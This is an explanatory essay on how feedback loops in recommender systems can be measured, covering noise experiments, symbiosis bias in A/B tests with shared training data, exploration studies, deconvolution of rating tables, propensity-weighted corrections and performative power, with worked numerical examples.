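The engineers in the shoppiness example train their classifier once. Its weights stay fixed while the click rates change, so the loop runs entirely through the model's inputs. Pagan and colleagues classify such loops as feature loops. Recommenders have them too. For example, YouTube's candidate model takes a viewer's recent history as an input, so watching a knife video today can change tomorrow's predictions even if nobody retrains the model. The noise method suits this part of a recommender's loop well.

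Retraining is harder to measure because one viewer's click changes weights that the model uses for everyone. Suppose that

next score = a + 0.2 × own current score + 0.6 × everyone's average current score

If the system raised everybody's score by 1, the next scores would rise by 0.8, so the gain is 0.8 and the multiplier is 5. Noise added independently to each person's score averages out across a large audience, so the average score barely moves and the regression gives a gain of 0.2, for a multiplier of 1.25. Collecting more data would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

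### Users who differ and users who change slowly

The additive assumption also means that everyone with the same published prediction gets the same feedback. If half the users have a gain of 0.9 and the other half have none, the method finds the average gain, 0.45, which implies a multiplier of 1.8. The true average multiplier is 5.5, because the two groups have multipliers of 10 and 1. Wager and colleagues suggest fitting the feedback separately for different groups, such as regions, but that works only if the analyst can tell the strongly affected users from the rest. One of the NeurIPS reviewers proposed treating additivity as an approximation that holds for small changes. That is reasonable for one cycle of small noise, but the error in the example comes from using an average gain to predict the effect of many cycles.

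The same reviewer noted that a prediction could also directly affect periods after the next one. This matters a great deal when people change slowly. In the earlier long-memory example, where only a tenth of people respond each round, raising the published prediction by 1 for a single cycle raises the next prediction by 0.08, which suggests a multiplier of 1.09. But that effect fades by only 2% a cycle, so the effects on all later predictions add up to 4. Adding the original increase of 1 gives the correct multiplier, 5.

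An analyst can check for this by comparing each prediction with the noise from several cycles earlier. In a one-step loop with a gain of 0.5, the effects should be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 after one, two and three cycles, so a slower decline is a sign of memory. One day of noise would stay in YouTube Music's training data for four weeks, so the memory need not come from the users.

### What a retrained recommender would need

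None of these papers sets out a version for a recommender that retrains, so the following design is an inference from the assumptions above.

The engineers would add the noise to the final score, just before ranking, and make sure that every later stage used the noisy score. If one stage kept using the raw score, the experiment would miss any feedback that passed through it. They would log the raw score and the noise together. After retraining, they would rescore every viewer-video pair that had received noise, including videos the viewer never saw. Rescoring only the videos that viewers saw would bias the result, because the noise affected which videos they saw.

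Two model runs could separate the feature loop from the retraining loop. Running the old model on the viewer's new history shows the effect of the changed inputs, and running the new model on the old history shows the effect of the changed weights. If noise of 0.1 raised the first score by 0.02 and the second by 0.03, the gains (score change divided by noise) would be 0.2 and 0.3, or about 0.5 together.

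Adding separate noise for each viewer would still miss the effects that spread through shared weights. To measure those, the engineers would have to add the same noise for everyone in a group and train a separate model on each group's data. Some platforms have isolated whole training sets for other purposes. The noise would also have to apply to one kind of video, such as knife videos, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Each group would count as a single data point. With 100 groups, and therefore 100 models, noise of 0.1 and group averages that naturally vary by 0.05 would give a standard error of 0.05, close to the figure for 50,000 independent viewers in the first example.

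To capture slow changes in users, the engineers could hold each group's noise constant for months instead of redrawing it every cycle. The effect would then build up, and dividing the final rise in the published score by the noise would give the multiplier directly, without assuming that feedback lasts only one step. In the population with a long memory, this would take more than a hundred cycles. Meanwhile, some viewers would get more knife videos than the model's predictions alone would give them, and others would get fewer.

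## What do platforms' own experiments show about shared training data?

Platforms compare recommenders with A/B tests, which randomly assign each user to one of two versions. Both versions usually keep retraining during the test on one pooled log of user responses, so each learns partly from responses to the other's recommendations. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error in the comparison symbiosis bias.

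Suppose a service tests a version that recommends more new videos (the treatment) against its current one (the control). As users in the treatment group try the new videos, the log gains evidence about which ones are good. The control version trains on the same log, so its users start to get the best new videos too. This narrows the gap between the groups, so the test understates the effect the new version would have if everyone had it.

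This makes it harder for engineers to choose between versions, but it is also evidence of the data route, in which logged responses alter later recommendations. The control version's code did not change, so if its users see different videos because of the other group, the shared training data is probably the reason. These experiments measure how training data affects the next predictions, and how those predictions affect what people see and watch. They provide little evidence about whether anyone's tastes have changed.

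### Own data and borrowed data

Brennan and colleagues, most of them at Google and the others at Berkeley, describe the bias with a model of where outcomes settle once the data have had their effect. For user i,

Yᵢ = β(zᵢ) + δ(zᵢ) × M + sum over users j of wᵢⱼ × γ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here Y is the outcome, such as hours watched, and z is 1 for a user in the treatment group and 0 for one in the control group. β is how well the user's version performs by itself, M is the number of items it can recommend, and δ is how much each item helps. The weight wᵢⱼ is how much user j's behaviour informs the recommendations for user i, and γ is the value of that information, which depends on both users' versions. The treatment learns from its own data (γ₁₁) and the control's (γ₁₀), while the control learns from its own data (γ₀₀) and the treatment's (γ₀₁).

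Take an invented case in which the weights for each user add up to 1 and both versions benefit equally from the catalogue. The treatment has a direct advantage of 1. Its own data are worth 3 to it and the control's data are worth 2. For the control, its own data are worth 2 and the treatment's are worth 2.8. With half the users in each group, the outcomes are as follows, leaving out the terms that both versions share:

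| Situation | Treatment | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same version | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary test, pooled log | 1 + (3 + 2)/2 = 3.5 | (2 + 2.8)/2 = 2.4 | 1.1 |

The ordinary test understates the benefit by almost half. The treatment scores 0.5 too low because half its data come from a less informative source, and the control scores 0.4 too high because it uses better data than it could produce on its own.

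A smaller test is even less accurate. If only 5% of users get the treatment, the measured difference is 1.01, hardly more than the direct advantage, because the new version trains almost entirely on the old version's data.

### Keeping the data apart

Brennan and colleagues compare three designs that limit how much each version in an A/B test trains on the other's data. They argue that the test should include the feedback loop within each version, since that loop will still exist after launch, and should remove only the loop between versions.

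In a data-diverted experiment, each version trains only on data from its own users. This stops the versions from borrowing each other's data but leaves each with less data than it would have after launch. In the invented case, half the data gives half the benefit, so the outcomes are 2.5 and 1, and the measured difference is 1.5. This assumption probably overstates the loss for a huge platform, where the first billion records improve a model more than the second billion.

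A cluster-randomised experiment assigns whole groups of users with similar viewing habits to the same version. All the data stay in the pool, but each user's recommendations draw mostly on data from people with the same version. If a fifth of the learning crosses between clusters, the measured difference is 1.82. This design is less precise because there are far fewer clusters than users. By the paper's rough approximation, putting a million users into 100 equal clusters could make the error 100 times as large.

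In a user-corpus co-diverted experiment, the platform splits both users and items, and people see only items from their own half. This is the only one of the three designs that can properly measure effects on items, such as how many new videos find an audience. But it shrinks the catalogue along with the data. In the invented case it gives 1.5, the same as data diversion, but it would understate the effect of a version that relied more on a large catalogue.

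They also simulated the designs with 100 users and 1,000 items, in a set-up inspired by Chaney and colleagues' simulation. In the worst cases, an ordinary test exaggerated how often users picked an item by nearly a factor of ten. In the main comparison, all three designs reduced the bias, co-diversion most and clustering least. But this ranking depended on the pair of recommenders and on how distinct the groups of users were. For one pair with very distinct groups, co-diversion was the most biased design of all.

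### The country test

The field evidence comes from a recommender with millions of users. In a 25% test, engineers randomly assigned whole countries, instead of individual users, to a version that boosted recently published content. Countries are natural clusters because people mostly watch what others in their country watch, but the separation is imperfect because some content crosses borders.

Brennan and colleagues measured each country's exposure to the treated countries by how much users in both had engaged with the same content before the test. Among control countries, those with more exposure watched more newly published content during the test. Among treated countries, the correlation was close to zero, probably because the boost already gave them plenty of new content and they had little to gain from other countries' data.

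They plot these relationships, scaled so that the average treated outcome is 1, but don't state the slopes. Under their model, the slope among control countries is γ₀₁ − γ₀₀, which is how much more valuable the treatment's data is to the control version than the control's own data. The slope among treated countries is γ₁₁ − γ₁₀. In an ordinary test with equal groups, the measured difference is too low by half the sum of the two slopes. In the invented case, the slopes are 0.8 and 1, which gives the missing 0.9.

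The result is good evidence that the treatment affected control countries, but weaker evidence that it did so through shared training data. Countries where people watch the same videos often share a language, so viewers may also send each other links across countries. Creators who suddenly gained viewers in a treated country may also have published more, and viewers in control countries would have seen the extra videos. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous.

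A stronger analysis would use the random assignment directly. A control country's exposure depends partly on its habits and partly on which of its neighbours were assigned the treatment. The researchers could simulate thousands of other possible assignments, calculate each country's average exposure across them, and test whether countries whose actual exposure was above that average watched more new content. This would account for lasting differences between countries, but not for the effects of links or creators.

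### What exploration was worth

Exploration has an obvious drawback, since users see some videos that the model doesn't expect them to like. Its benefits come later and reach everyone who shares the data, so an ordinary A/B test tends to make exploration look useless or harmful. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure these benefits on a short-video platform that serves billions of people.

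The first experiment was co-diverted, pairing 5% of users with 5% of the videos in each group. This pairing preserves the ratio of users to videos. If a million users each try one new video and there are a million new videos, each video gets one trial on average. If only 5% of those users explored the whole catalogue, each video would average a twentieth of a trial, and the experiment would hardly change anything.

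The control group had the platform's normal system. In the treatment group, engineers reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. A video lost this help once it had received a set number of positive responses, and only then did the researchers start counting its later successes. The treatment increased the number of successful videos at every level:

| Positive responses needed, after the help ended | Time allowed | Change in number of videos |
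|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The three-month results are more striking because they suggest that the normal system had been missing potential hits as well as minor successes. But people's time on the app is unlikely to have grown by half, so many of those responses presumably replaced responses to videos outside the count, such as older ones.

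The gap between the groups also widened over time. Su and colleagues attribute this to creators, who made more videos that found an audience when the system recommended new work. They don't give details, but this is some evidence that a recommender shapes its training data through its effect on creators.

To link successful videos to user satisfaction, Su and colleagues then removed a random share of the catalogue for each user. They used a model that predicts survey answers to classify interactions as satisfactory. Over four weeks, the number of daily users with satisfactory interactions fell, and it fell further when more of the catalogue was removed. The relationship was roughly linear, but the experiment only shrank the catalogue, and they warn that the benefit of enlarging it could level off.

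Their most relevant experiment for the feedback loop, a 5% data-diverted test, is in an appendix. First, some users got the normal ranker and others got one that used Thompson sampling, and the engineers kept the two groups' logs separate. They then trained one model on each log and served both through the normal system, with no exploration, so the models differed only in whose behaviour they had learned from. The model trained on the exploring group's log left users more satisfied, and its advantage kept growing over three months.

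The serving system was the same for both, so this is the cleanest evidence here that a recommender's past choices affect its later performance through the log. In Brennan's terms, it estimates something close to γ₀₁ − γ₀₀, though with far less data than the full platform has.

### Choosing the wrong winner

A company may not care whether a new version is 20% or 25% better, as long as the test picks the right version. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) examine when symbiosis bias reverses the result. They study bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards and learn from the rewards they receive.

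In the earlier example, an unlucky sample led a recommender to stop showing the cookery video. That recommender is greedy, meaning it always shows the video with the best record. By itself it loses 20,000 clicks per million viewers, since 12% would click on the cookery video and only 10% click on the knife video. If it is tested against a recommender that explores, and both learn from a pooled log, the explorer keeps trying both videos and the greedy recommender uses the results to switch to the cookery video. From then on it always shows the better video, while the explorer still shows the knife video occasionally to check. The greedy recommender will therefore do better in the test, even though it would do much worse without the explorer's data.

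Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure loss relative to always choosing the best option. When the greedy algorithm runs alone, its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of users, T. When it shares data with a suitable exploring algorithm, its expected loss stays below a constant. The test's estimate of the difference between the two algorithms' losses then has the wrong sign and grows only with the logarithm of T, although the true difference grows in proportion to T.

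An algorithm that explores too much, by contrast, still looks worse in the shared test, because its wasted recommendations affect only its own users. For two standard families of exploring algorithms, the paper shows that sharing data changes neither the sign of the result nor its order of magnitude.

They also propose a check that companies can run during a normal launch, as they gradually give a new version to more users. If average performance across all users falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the test has probably picked the wrong version, because fewer explorers are left to learn from. A seasonal decline could look the same, so a company would need to raise and lower that version's share of traffic more than once to be confident.

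The proofs cover simple bandits, not large neural rankers, but the mechanism requires only that one group bears the downside of exploration and both groups benefit from it.

### When identical recommenders drift apart

A platform can also keep the log pooled and adjust how it trains on the data. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) proposes weighting each record according to how likely it was to come from each version.

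Suppose each version makes 100 recommendations. The treatment recommends 60 long videos and 40 short ones, and the control does the reverse, so the pooled log has 100 of each. The treatment has half the users but produced 60% of the long-video records, so each of those records gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 when the treatment model is trained. Each short-video record gets 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The weighted log has the equivalent of 120 long videos and 80 short ones, the same 60/40 mix that the treatment produces by itself. The 200 weighted records have an effective sample size of about 192, while separating the logs would leave only 100 records for each model.

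Si proves that no other weights recover the right mix with less variance. The method assumes that people's responses to a video and its features don't depend on which version recommended it, although it can be extended to cases where they do. A second model has to estimate the weights, and Brennan and colleagues think this may be hard in practice.

Si tested it on simulated users, with two versions that differed slightly in how much they valued people finishing a video. One outcome was the share of short videos recommended:

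| Training during the test | Bias | Spread of estimates across 100 tests | False positives with identical versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled log | 0.018 | 0.002 | 4% |
| No retraining | 0.011 | 0.001 | 6% |
| Separate logs | −0.003 | 0.015 | 94% |
| Weighted log | 0.002 | 0.004 | 45% |

The last column comes from A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version and a sound method should find a difference only 5% of the time. With separate logs, the standard analysis found a difference in 94% of tests. The two copies really did recommend different shares of short videos, because each had trained on different users and then on the results of its own recommendations. The standard error accounts for random differences between users but not between models, so it was about a fifteenth of the true spread.

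False positives like these are a risk in data-diverted tests generally, including field tests whose error bars ignore differences between models. They also suggest a way to look for a feedback loop, since a stronger positive loop should make identical copies drift further apart. But models trained on small batches of data, as these were, also fluctuate without feedback, so a platform would have to compare the drift with that of two copies trained on separate samples from a log that neither had influenced.

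### A sleep reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a newer field experiment that tracked the effects of temporarily boosting certain videos for weeks afterwards. It took place on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users, where 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a fixed bonus to these videos' scores for a random 10% of users. The bonus stopped for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

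The researchers analysed 100,000 users from each group. In the treatment group, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks after it ended. Their explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Users' responses to the reminders revealed this interest, and the system then recommended more celebrity content.

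About 18.5% of the treatment group got a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the campaign worked only through the reminders, the whole increase came from the extra 16%, who must have raised their use by about 13% of an average user's time, or around a quarter of an hour a day. That is a large effect for one boosted clip of under thirty seconds, but it is more plausible if the recommender followed the clip with many similar videos, as Luo and colleagues propose.

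The study recorded recommendations as well as viewing, and it reports that later feeds gave more weight to related content. This supports the study's explanation but doesn't separate the effect of the campaign's data on the feed from a change in the users themselves. Someone who discovered a new favourite comedian through a reminder would also have watched more afterwards, and the feed would have changed in the same way. The platform could have separated the two effects by removing the campaign's records from both the training data and the viewing histories for a random half of the treated users. Any lasting increase in viewing among those users would then be due to a change in the users themselves.

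The comparison probably also misses some of what the model learned. If responses to the reminders changed weights that the model uses for everyone, the control group's recommendations changed too, and the difference between the groups includes only the changes specific to treated users.

### From symbiosis bias to loop gain

Symbiosis bias is a poor measure of loop strength because it depends on how much the two tested versions differ. If a platform tests two near-identical versions, they produce equally useful data, so all four γ terms are the same and the bias is zero, even if each version has a loop gain of 0.9. A test of a greedy recommender against one that explores can have a large bias even if neither would amplify a push very much.

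The size of the effect also depends on which change the platform tests. Su and colleagues ran a second co-diverted experiment with a gentler form of exploration, a version of Thompson sampling. The number of videos passing 100 positive responses within a week rose by 5.3%, compared with 119.4% when the engineers reserved slots. Both figures are for the same outcome on the same platform, so neither could serve as the platform's score in a ranking of companies.

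The γ terms are also in the wrong units for the gain g. They measure how useful the data are, in hours watched or satisfied users, whereas estimating g requires a change of known size in the score and a record of how later scores responded. The sleep-reminder experiment came close to meeting these requirements, because the platform directly changed a score for randomly chosen users and observed what happened for weeks. But the platform did not tell the researchers how large the bonus was, so they couldn't have calculated a gain even from complete records of later scores.

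A platform that knew the size of the bonus it adds to scores could get a partial estimate from a country test. Suppose it adds 0.1 to the scores of new videos in the treated countries and, after one round of retraining, compares the raw scores of those videos across control countries. If the scores are 0.02 higher in countries where half of the model's learning comes from treated countries than in countries where none does, full exposure should raise them by about 0.04. The gain through shared data is then 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. Unlike noise added separately for each viewer, this method would detect effects that pass through shared weights. It would miss the effect of each viewer's history on their own recommendations and any change in taste that takes longer than one cycle to appear.

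## Can the loop be detected in recorded ratings alone?

Platforms can run experiments on their own systems, but outside researchers often have only a table of who rated what. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2016) tried to work backwards from such a table to the one users would have produced without a recommender. They scored twelve datasets by how much a recommender seemed to have affected them, an early attempt to rank real systems by influence. If the score works, it measures the combined effect of two links, from prediction to exposure and from exposure to recorded response, accumulated over all past cycles, but it doesn't measure g.

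The one-variable loop shows why it is hard to detect feedback from ratings alone. A score that has settled at 2 could come from an outside push of 2 with no feedback, a push of 1 with a gain of 0.5, or a push of 0.2 with a gain of 0.9. Ratings are ambiguous in the same way. If two people both gave top marks to the same five obscure horror films, they may share a taste, or the recommender may have shown those films to both of them. Sinha and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true ratings without strong assumptions, and their method relies on five.

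### Working backwards

The first assumption is that the recommender works from similarities between items:

observed ratings = true ratings + H ⊙ (observed ratings × S)

S contains the similarity between each pair of items, so the product in brackets is what a simple recommender would predict. H is 1 where a user followed a recommendation and agreed with it, and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The "true" ratings still include the influence of advertising and friends.

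Finding H would require interviewing the users. The second assumption therefore replaces it with a probability of following a recommendation, the same for every user and item. The third is that the recommender barely changes each user's average rating or the overall size of each item's ratings. The fourth is that the probabilities from successive rounds combine into powers of a single number, α. The fifth is that the rounds' effects shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. With R for the table of ratings, adjusted for those averages and sizes, this gives

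R_obs = R_true × (I + αM + α²M² + α³M³ + …), where M = R_trueᵀR_true

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks a table of ratings into patterns, such as one group of viewers rating horror above romance. Each pattern has a strength, σ. In this model the loop changes only the strengths:

σ_obs = σ_true / (1 − α × σ_true²)

This is the multiplier from the one-variable loop, with a separate gain of α × σ_true² for each pattern. Solving for the true strength gives the paper's main formula:

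σ_true = −1/(2α × σ_obs) + √(1/(4α² × σ_obs²) + 1/α)

With α = 1, an observed strength of 2 becomes a true strength of 0.78, which implies a gain of 0.61. An observed strength of 10 becomes 0.95, which implies a gain of 0.90.

Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 for every real dataset instead of estimating it, because that separates the observed and recovered ratings most clearly. The formula then gives a strong loop for every strong pattern, whatever produced the pattern. The implied gain is always above 0 and below 1, so the formula can't be used to detect either the absence of a loop or a runaway loop. Sinha and colleagues say that their last three assumptions keep the recommender's effects from dominating.

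The implied gain also depends on the size of the catalogue. The method rescales the ratings so that the squares of the observed strengths add up to the number of items. If the main pattern accounts for a quarter of that total, its strength is 5 in a catalogue of 100 items and 50 in a catalogue of 10,000. The implied gain is 0.82 for the smaller catalogue and 0.98 for the larger one, although the pattern is equally dominant in both.

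To compute the published score, Sinha and colleagues plot each item's recovered ratings against its observed ones and fit a straight line by a method that ignores outliers. They then rotate and rescale the plot, and count a rating as affected by the loop if it lies further from the line than along it. The dataset's score is the share of affected ratings.

### The twelve scores

| Dataset | Items | Patterns used | Ratings per item (approx.) | Score |
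|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-10M | 7,259 | 1,500 | 1,360 | 0.382 |
| MovieLens-1M | 2,514 | 2,514 | 390 | 0.303 |
| MovieLens-100K | 603 | 603 | 140 | 0.283 |
| Netflix | 16,795 | 1,500 | 5,950 | 0.266 |
| BeerAdvocate | 9,146 | 1,500 | 150 | 0.222 |
| Wine Ratings | 8,772 | 1,500 | 36 | 0.160 |
| RateBeer | 20,129 | 1,500 | 120 | 0.153 |
| MusicLab-Strong | 48 | 48 | 490 | 0.151 |
| Fine Foods | 5,015 | 1,500 | 66 | 0.121 |
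| MusicLab-Weak | 48 | 48 | 520 | 0.107 |
| Jester-1 | 100 | 100 | 6,150 | 0.049 |
| Jester-2 | 140 | 140 | 12,300 | 0.039 |

Sinha and colleagues attribute the rise across the three MovieLens samples to effects that accumulated over time. The samples also differ in size, though, and the calculation used every pattern in the two smaller ones but only 1,500 of 7,259 in the largest. A NIPS reviewer of *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2016) noticed that the scores for films, alcohol and food seemed to follow the number of ratings per item. The rank correlation for those eight datasets is about 0.74, but it disappears once Jester and MusicLab are included, so ratings per item can't be the whole explanation either.

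The loop also has little time to affect individual MovieLens users. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, found that about half of users entered all their ratings in a single day and 86% within five days. Their data run from 2015 to 2018, later than the three samples. Most users were rating films they had already seen elsewhere, and the site's recommender influenced which films they rated. Effects could still accumulate across users, because each person's ratings shape the lists shown to later users. The site may also affect the ratings themselves, because users see the predicted rating when they hover over a title, according to *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022).

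The claim about Netflix is weaker still. Sinha and colleagues infer from Netflix's lower score that its recommender probably matched people's true tastes better than MovieLens's did, presumably because recommending what people would have liked anyway leaves little trace. But a low score could also mean that people ignored their recommendations or that the site had no recommender, which is the paper's explanation for Jester's scores, the lowest of the twelve. The paper has no separate measure of quality that could show whether Netflix's recommender was better.

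All three alcohol datasets scored higher than Fine Foods, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that shared features, such as a wine's age or a beer's strength, affect people's ratings. That effect would be a matter of taste, and the researchers don't seem to notice that if taste can raise the score, a high score isn't evidence of a recommender.

The same problem affects Sinha and colleagues' most striking check, which scored individual Netflix titles. Television shows were most common among the lowest-scoring titles, and Indian films became more common towards the top. For 31 of 40 shows, the first season scored higher than the second. Sinha and colleagues had expected these results, reasoning that viewers choose shows for themselves and that immigrants might use recommendations to find films from home. But viewers who like Indian films would form a distinct group in the ratings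 even if they found every film through friends.

### Checking the method against known cases

The method worked well on simulated data, identifying which ratings had come from recommendations and producing an overall score that rose in line with the true effect. The simulated recommender used item similarities, as the first assumption requires. The simulated users had unusually simple tastes. Each item had one underlying quality, and users' ratings of it differed only because of how they used the rating scale, how strongly they responded to quality, and random noise, so no group of users preferred particular genres. A harder test would simulate groups with distinct tastes and no recommender, then check whether the score stayed near zero.

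The real-world checks rest on mistakes about the data. Sinha and colleagues treat Jester as a site without a recommender, but the paper they cite for it, *Eigentaste* (Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues, 2001), describes a system that recommends jokes. Users first rated a fixed set of jokes (ten from March 1999 onward), and Jester then recommended more and collected ratings on those. *Jester joke ratings (1999-2003)*, an entry in the Netzschleuder catalogue of network data, lists one group of 24,938 users who rated 15 to 35 jokes each. This fits the Jester-1 dataset, whose users averaged about 25 ratings. If ten of those ratings were for the fixed set, Jester may have chosen up to 60% of the jokes rated. Its influence could still have been small, since people rated whatever joke came next, but Jester's low score doesn't validate the method.

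MusicLab was an experimental website where people listened to songs by unknown bands, rated them and could download them. *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) shows that 5,708 of the 7,149 participants in the first experiment, which matches the "weak" dataset, saw download counts. This contradicts Sinha and colleagues' account, in which participants in the "weak" dataset saw no counts and those in the "strong" one did. The main difference was that the second experiment also sorted the songs by popularity for most participants. The second experiment's higher score could still reflect feedback, and a list sorted by popularity is closer to a recommender than a count beside a title. But the two experiments were run one after the other, and many ratings in both came from people who saw counts.

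The MusicLab data would allow a much better check. In the second experiment, Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned 1,446 people to see the songs in random order without download counts. They split the rest among eight "worlds" of about 720 people each, with the songs in each world sorted by that world's downloads. Researchers could compute the score for each world and for random samples of 720 people from the group without counts. If the method detects feedback, the eight worlds should score higher than the samples.

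### Adjusting for what the last model predicted

One NIPS reviewer called the recovery of true ratings "ill-posed", meaning that the data don't determine a single answer. Extra data can help more than extra assumptions. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) builds on the fact that past ratings affect the next recommendations only through the model fitted to them. An analyst who knows how likely that model was to show each item to each user can correct for its recommendations.

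Suppose 30% of 1,000 keen viewers would click on a knife video, as would 10% of 1,000 other viewers. The model shows the video to 80% of the keen viewers and 20% of the others. The log has 240 clicks from 800 keen viewers and 20 from 200 others, a click rate of 26%. If all 2,000 viewers were shown the video, the rate would be 20%. Krauth and colleagues' method divides each record by the probability that the viewer was shown the video, so the 240 clicks count as 300 and the 20 count as 100. That makes 400 clicks from 2,000 viewers, or 20%.

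The method fails if some recommendations had no chance of happening, as when a service never shows anyone the same item twice. Krauth and colleagues handle this by using responses from times when the item could have been shown. This requires them to assume that a person's response to an item stays the same over time and that recommending one item doesn't affect responses to others. The basic version therefore corrects for the data route but assumes the user route has no effect, although they describe an extension for tastes that change.

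In simulations, the correction improved predictions. On one benchmark, it reduced the mean squared error from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier method. A model trained on randomly chosen items usually did even better.

Their definition of the loop's effect is more useful for measurement than their correction. They compare a recommender trained on responses to its own recommendations with a "shadow" version trained on responses to random ones. The effect of feedback is the difference between the two versions' results on whatever measure the researcher chooses. A simulation can compute this exactly. A platform could approximate it by showing random items to a small share of its users and training a second model on their responses, provided it also cut the ordinary log to the same size.

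Feedback had opposite effects on similarity between users in two simulated worlds. In one built from MovieLens data, training on feedback made users' recommendations more alike than training on random data did. In a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulated world, it made them less alike. Similar behaviour among users in a log is therefore an unreliable sign of a loop.

### Replaying a random log

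Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*, used real clicks to compare closed-loop feedback with feedback from random exposure. For 15 days, Yahoo's front page had shown visitors news articles drawn at random from a pool. The researchers ran their own recommender through one day of this log. Whenever its choice matched the article Yahoo had shown, they kept the record and updated the model, and they discarded all other records. The remaining records approximate the log that the recommender would have collected if it had been running the page.

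They then trained and tested new models on each log, scoring them from 0 to 1, with higher scores for ranking clicked articles near the top. BPR, a standard ranking model, scored 0.22 on the random log and 0.85 on a log collected using its own recommendations. Clicks are much easier to predict when the log contains mostly the few articles that the recommender favours. Khritankov's house-price model looked more accurate as its feedback loop developed for a similar reason.

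Jadidinejad and colleagues put more weight on a change in the models' ranking. WARP, a rival model, beat BPR on the random log but lost to it on BPR's own log. Both differences are well within the margins of error, so the fourfold rise in measured accuracy is the firmer result. Exploration reduced the inflation unevenly. When the deployed recommender picked articles at random, with higher-scoring articles more likely to be picked, WARP's result on its own log fell from 0.80 to 0.58, while BPR's fell only from 0.85 to 0.80.

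This replay covers only the data route. Yahoo's visitors saw random articles throughout, so the simulated recommender could not change their habits. The inflation measures how predictable the log became, and it isn't a gain because there is no known change in a score to compare it with.

### What would have to be logged

Jadidinejad and colleagues note that most public datasets don't even reveal which recommender was running. Each further kind of record would let an analyst estimate something that ratings alone can't:

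| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every item shown, with its position, including those users ignored | Telling "never saw it" from "saw it and passed" |
| The probability that the live model would show each item | Correcting estimates of taste for the model's choices |
| Responses to a random sample of items | Comparing the ordinary model with a shadow model |
| Random changes to scores, and the next model's scores for the same users and items | Estimating g, as with noise added to live predictions |
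| Later responses to random items, from users randomly given different feeds | Testing whether exposure changed people's tastes |

A platform can't add most of this afterwards. Old logs are usable only if the platform added some randomness at the time, as Yahoo did with its articles and ZOZOTOWN did with the positions of its recommendations.

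## How far can a ranking move its users at one moment?

Outsiders can't add randomness to a platform's old logs, but they can add it to what volunteers see now, for instance by swapping two search results inside a volunteer's browser. The effect on clicks is evidence of the platform's performative power. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define this as the largest average change in participants' data that a firm could cause by an algorithmic action open to it:

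P = largest value, over all actions f, of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is participant u's data under the current system, z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm took action f, and dist measures how far apart the two are. E is the average over random variation. The definition covers one part of the feedback loop, the ranking's effect on people's behaviour.

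### Four choices that set the number

An analyst has to choose the population, the set of actions, the data and the distance before P has a value. Hardt and colleagues discuss two versions for a video platform:

| Choice | Power over viewers | Power over video makers |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Viewers | Channel owners |
| Actions | Models the platform could deploy | The same |
| Data | Time spent on one genre | Length, type and description of videos |
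| Distance | Difference in minutes | Cost of making the change, or harm to viewers |

P depends most on which actions the analyst allows the platform. If the platform can only swap the top two videos, P may be small. If it can also remove every knife video, P is at least the average time that people now spend watching them, and every platform can remove videos from its own catalogue. Two platforms' values of P are therefore comparable only if the analyst allowed both the same kinds of action.

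P depends on which population it averages over, and as with the Wasserstein distance, a large effect on a few people can look small in an average over everyone. An update that moves 1% of viewers by 100 minutes each gives a P of 1 minute for the whole audience and 100 minutes for the affected group. Opposite changes don't cancel, because the formula takes each participant's distance before averaging.

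P is the largest effect of any action in the set, so the effect of any one action is a lower bound on P. If an experiment moves viewers by three minutes on average, P is at least 3. A null result proves very little, because another update might have moved viewers much further, or the tested one might have moved them in opposite directions, which would cancel out in the average.

### How much could a firm gain by steering?

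Ordinary retraining fits people as they are, while steering makes them easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power has little to gain from steering:

risk of the ordinarily trained model ≤ lowest achievable risk + 4 × L × P

As before, L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The set of actions here is every model the firm could deploy. Deploying any of these models moves the data at most P from their current position, so the data from any two models are at most 2P apart. Judging a model on one of these datasets instead of the other changes its risk by at most 2LP. The proof uses this bound twice, once for the trained model and once for the optimal one, which gives 4LP.

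The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example with two groups of viewers, suppose the firm can deploy only the stable model or the optimal one. Moving from the first to the second changes each group's click rate by 1.7 percentage points, and L is about 0.67, so the bound is 0.044. The actual gain is less than 0.005.

The theorem is also hard to apply in practice because it requires an upper bound on P, and experiments provide lower bounds. A regulator who measured a small effect from one update therefore couldn't use the theorem to conclude that the firm had no reason to steer.

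### Monopoly, personalisation and competition

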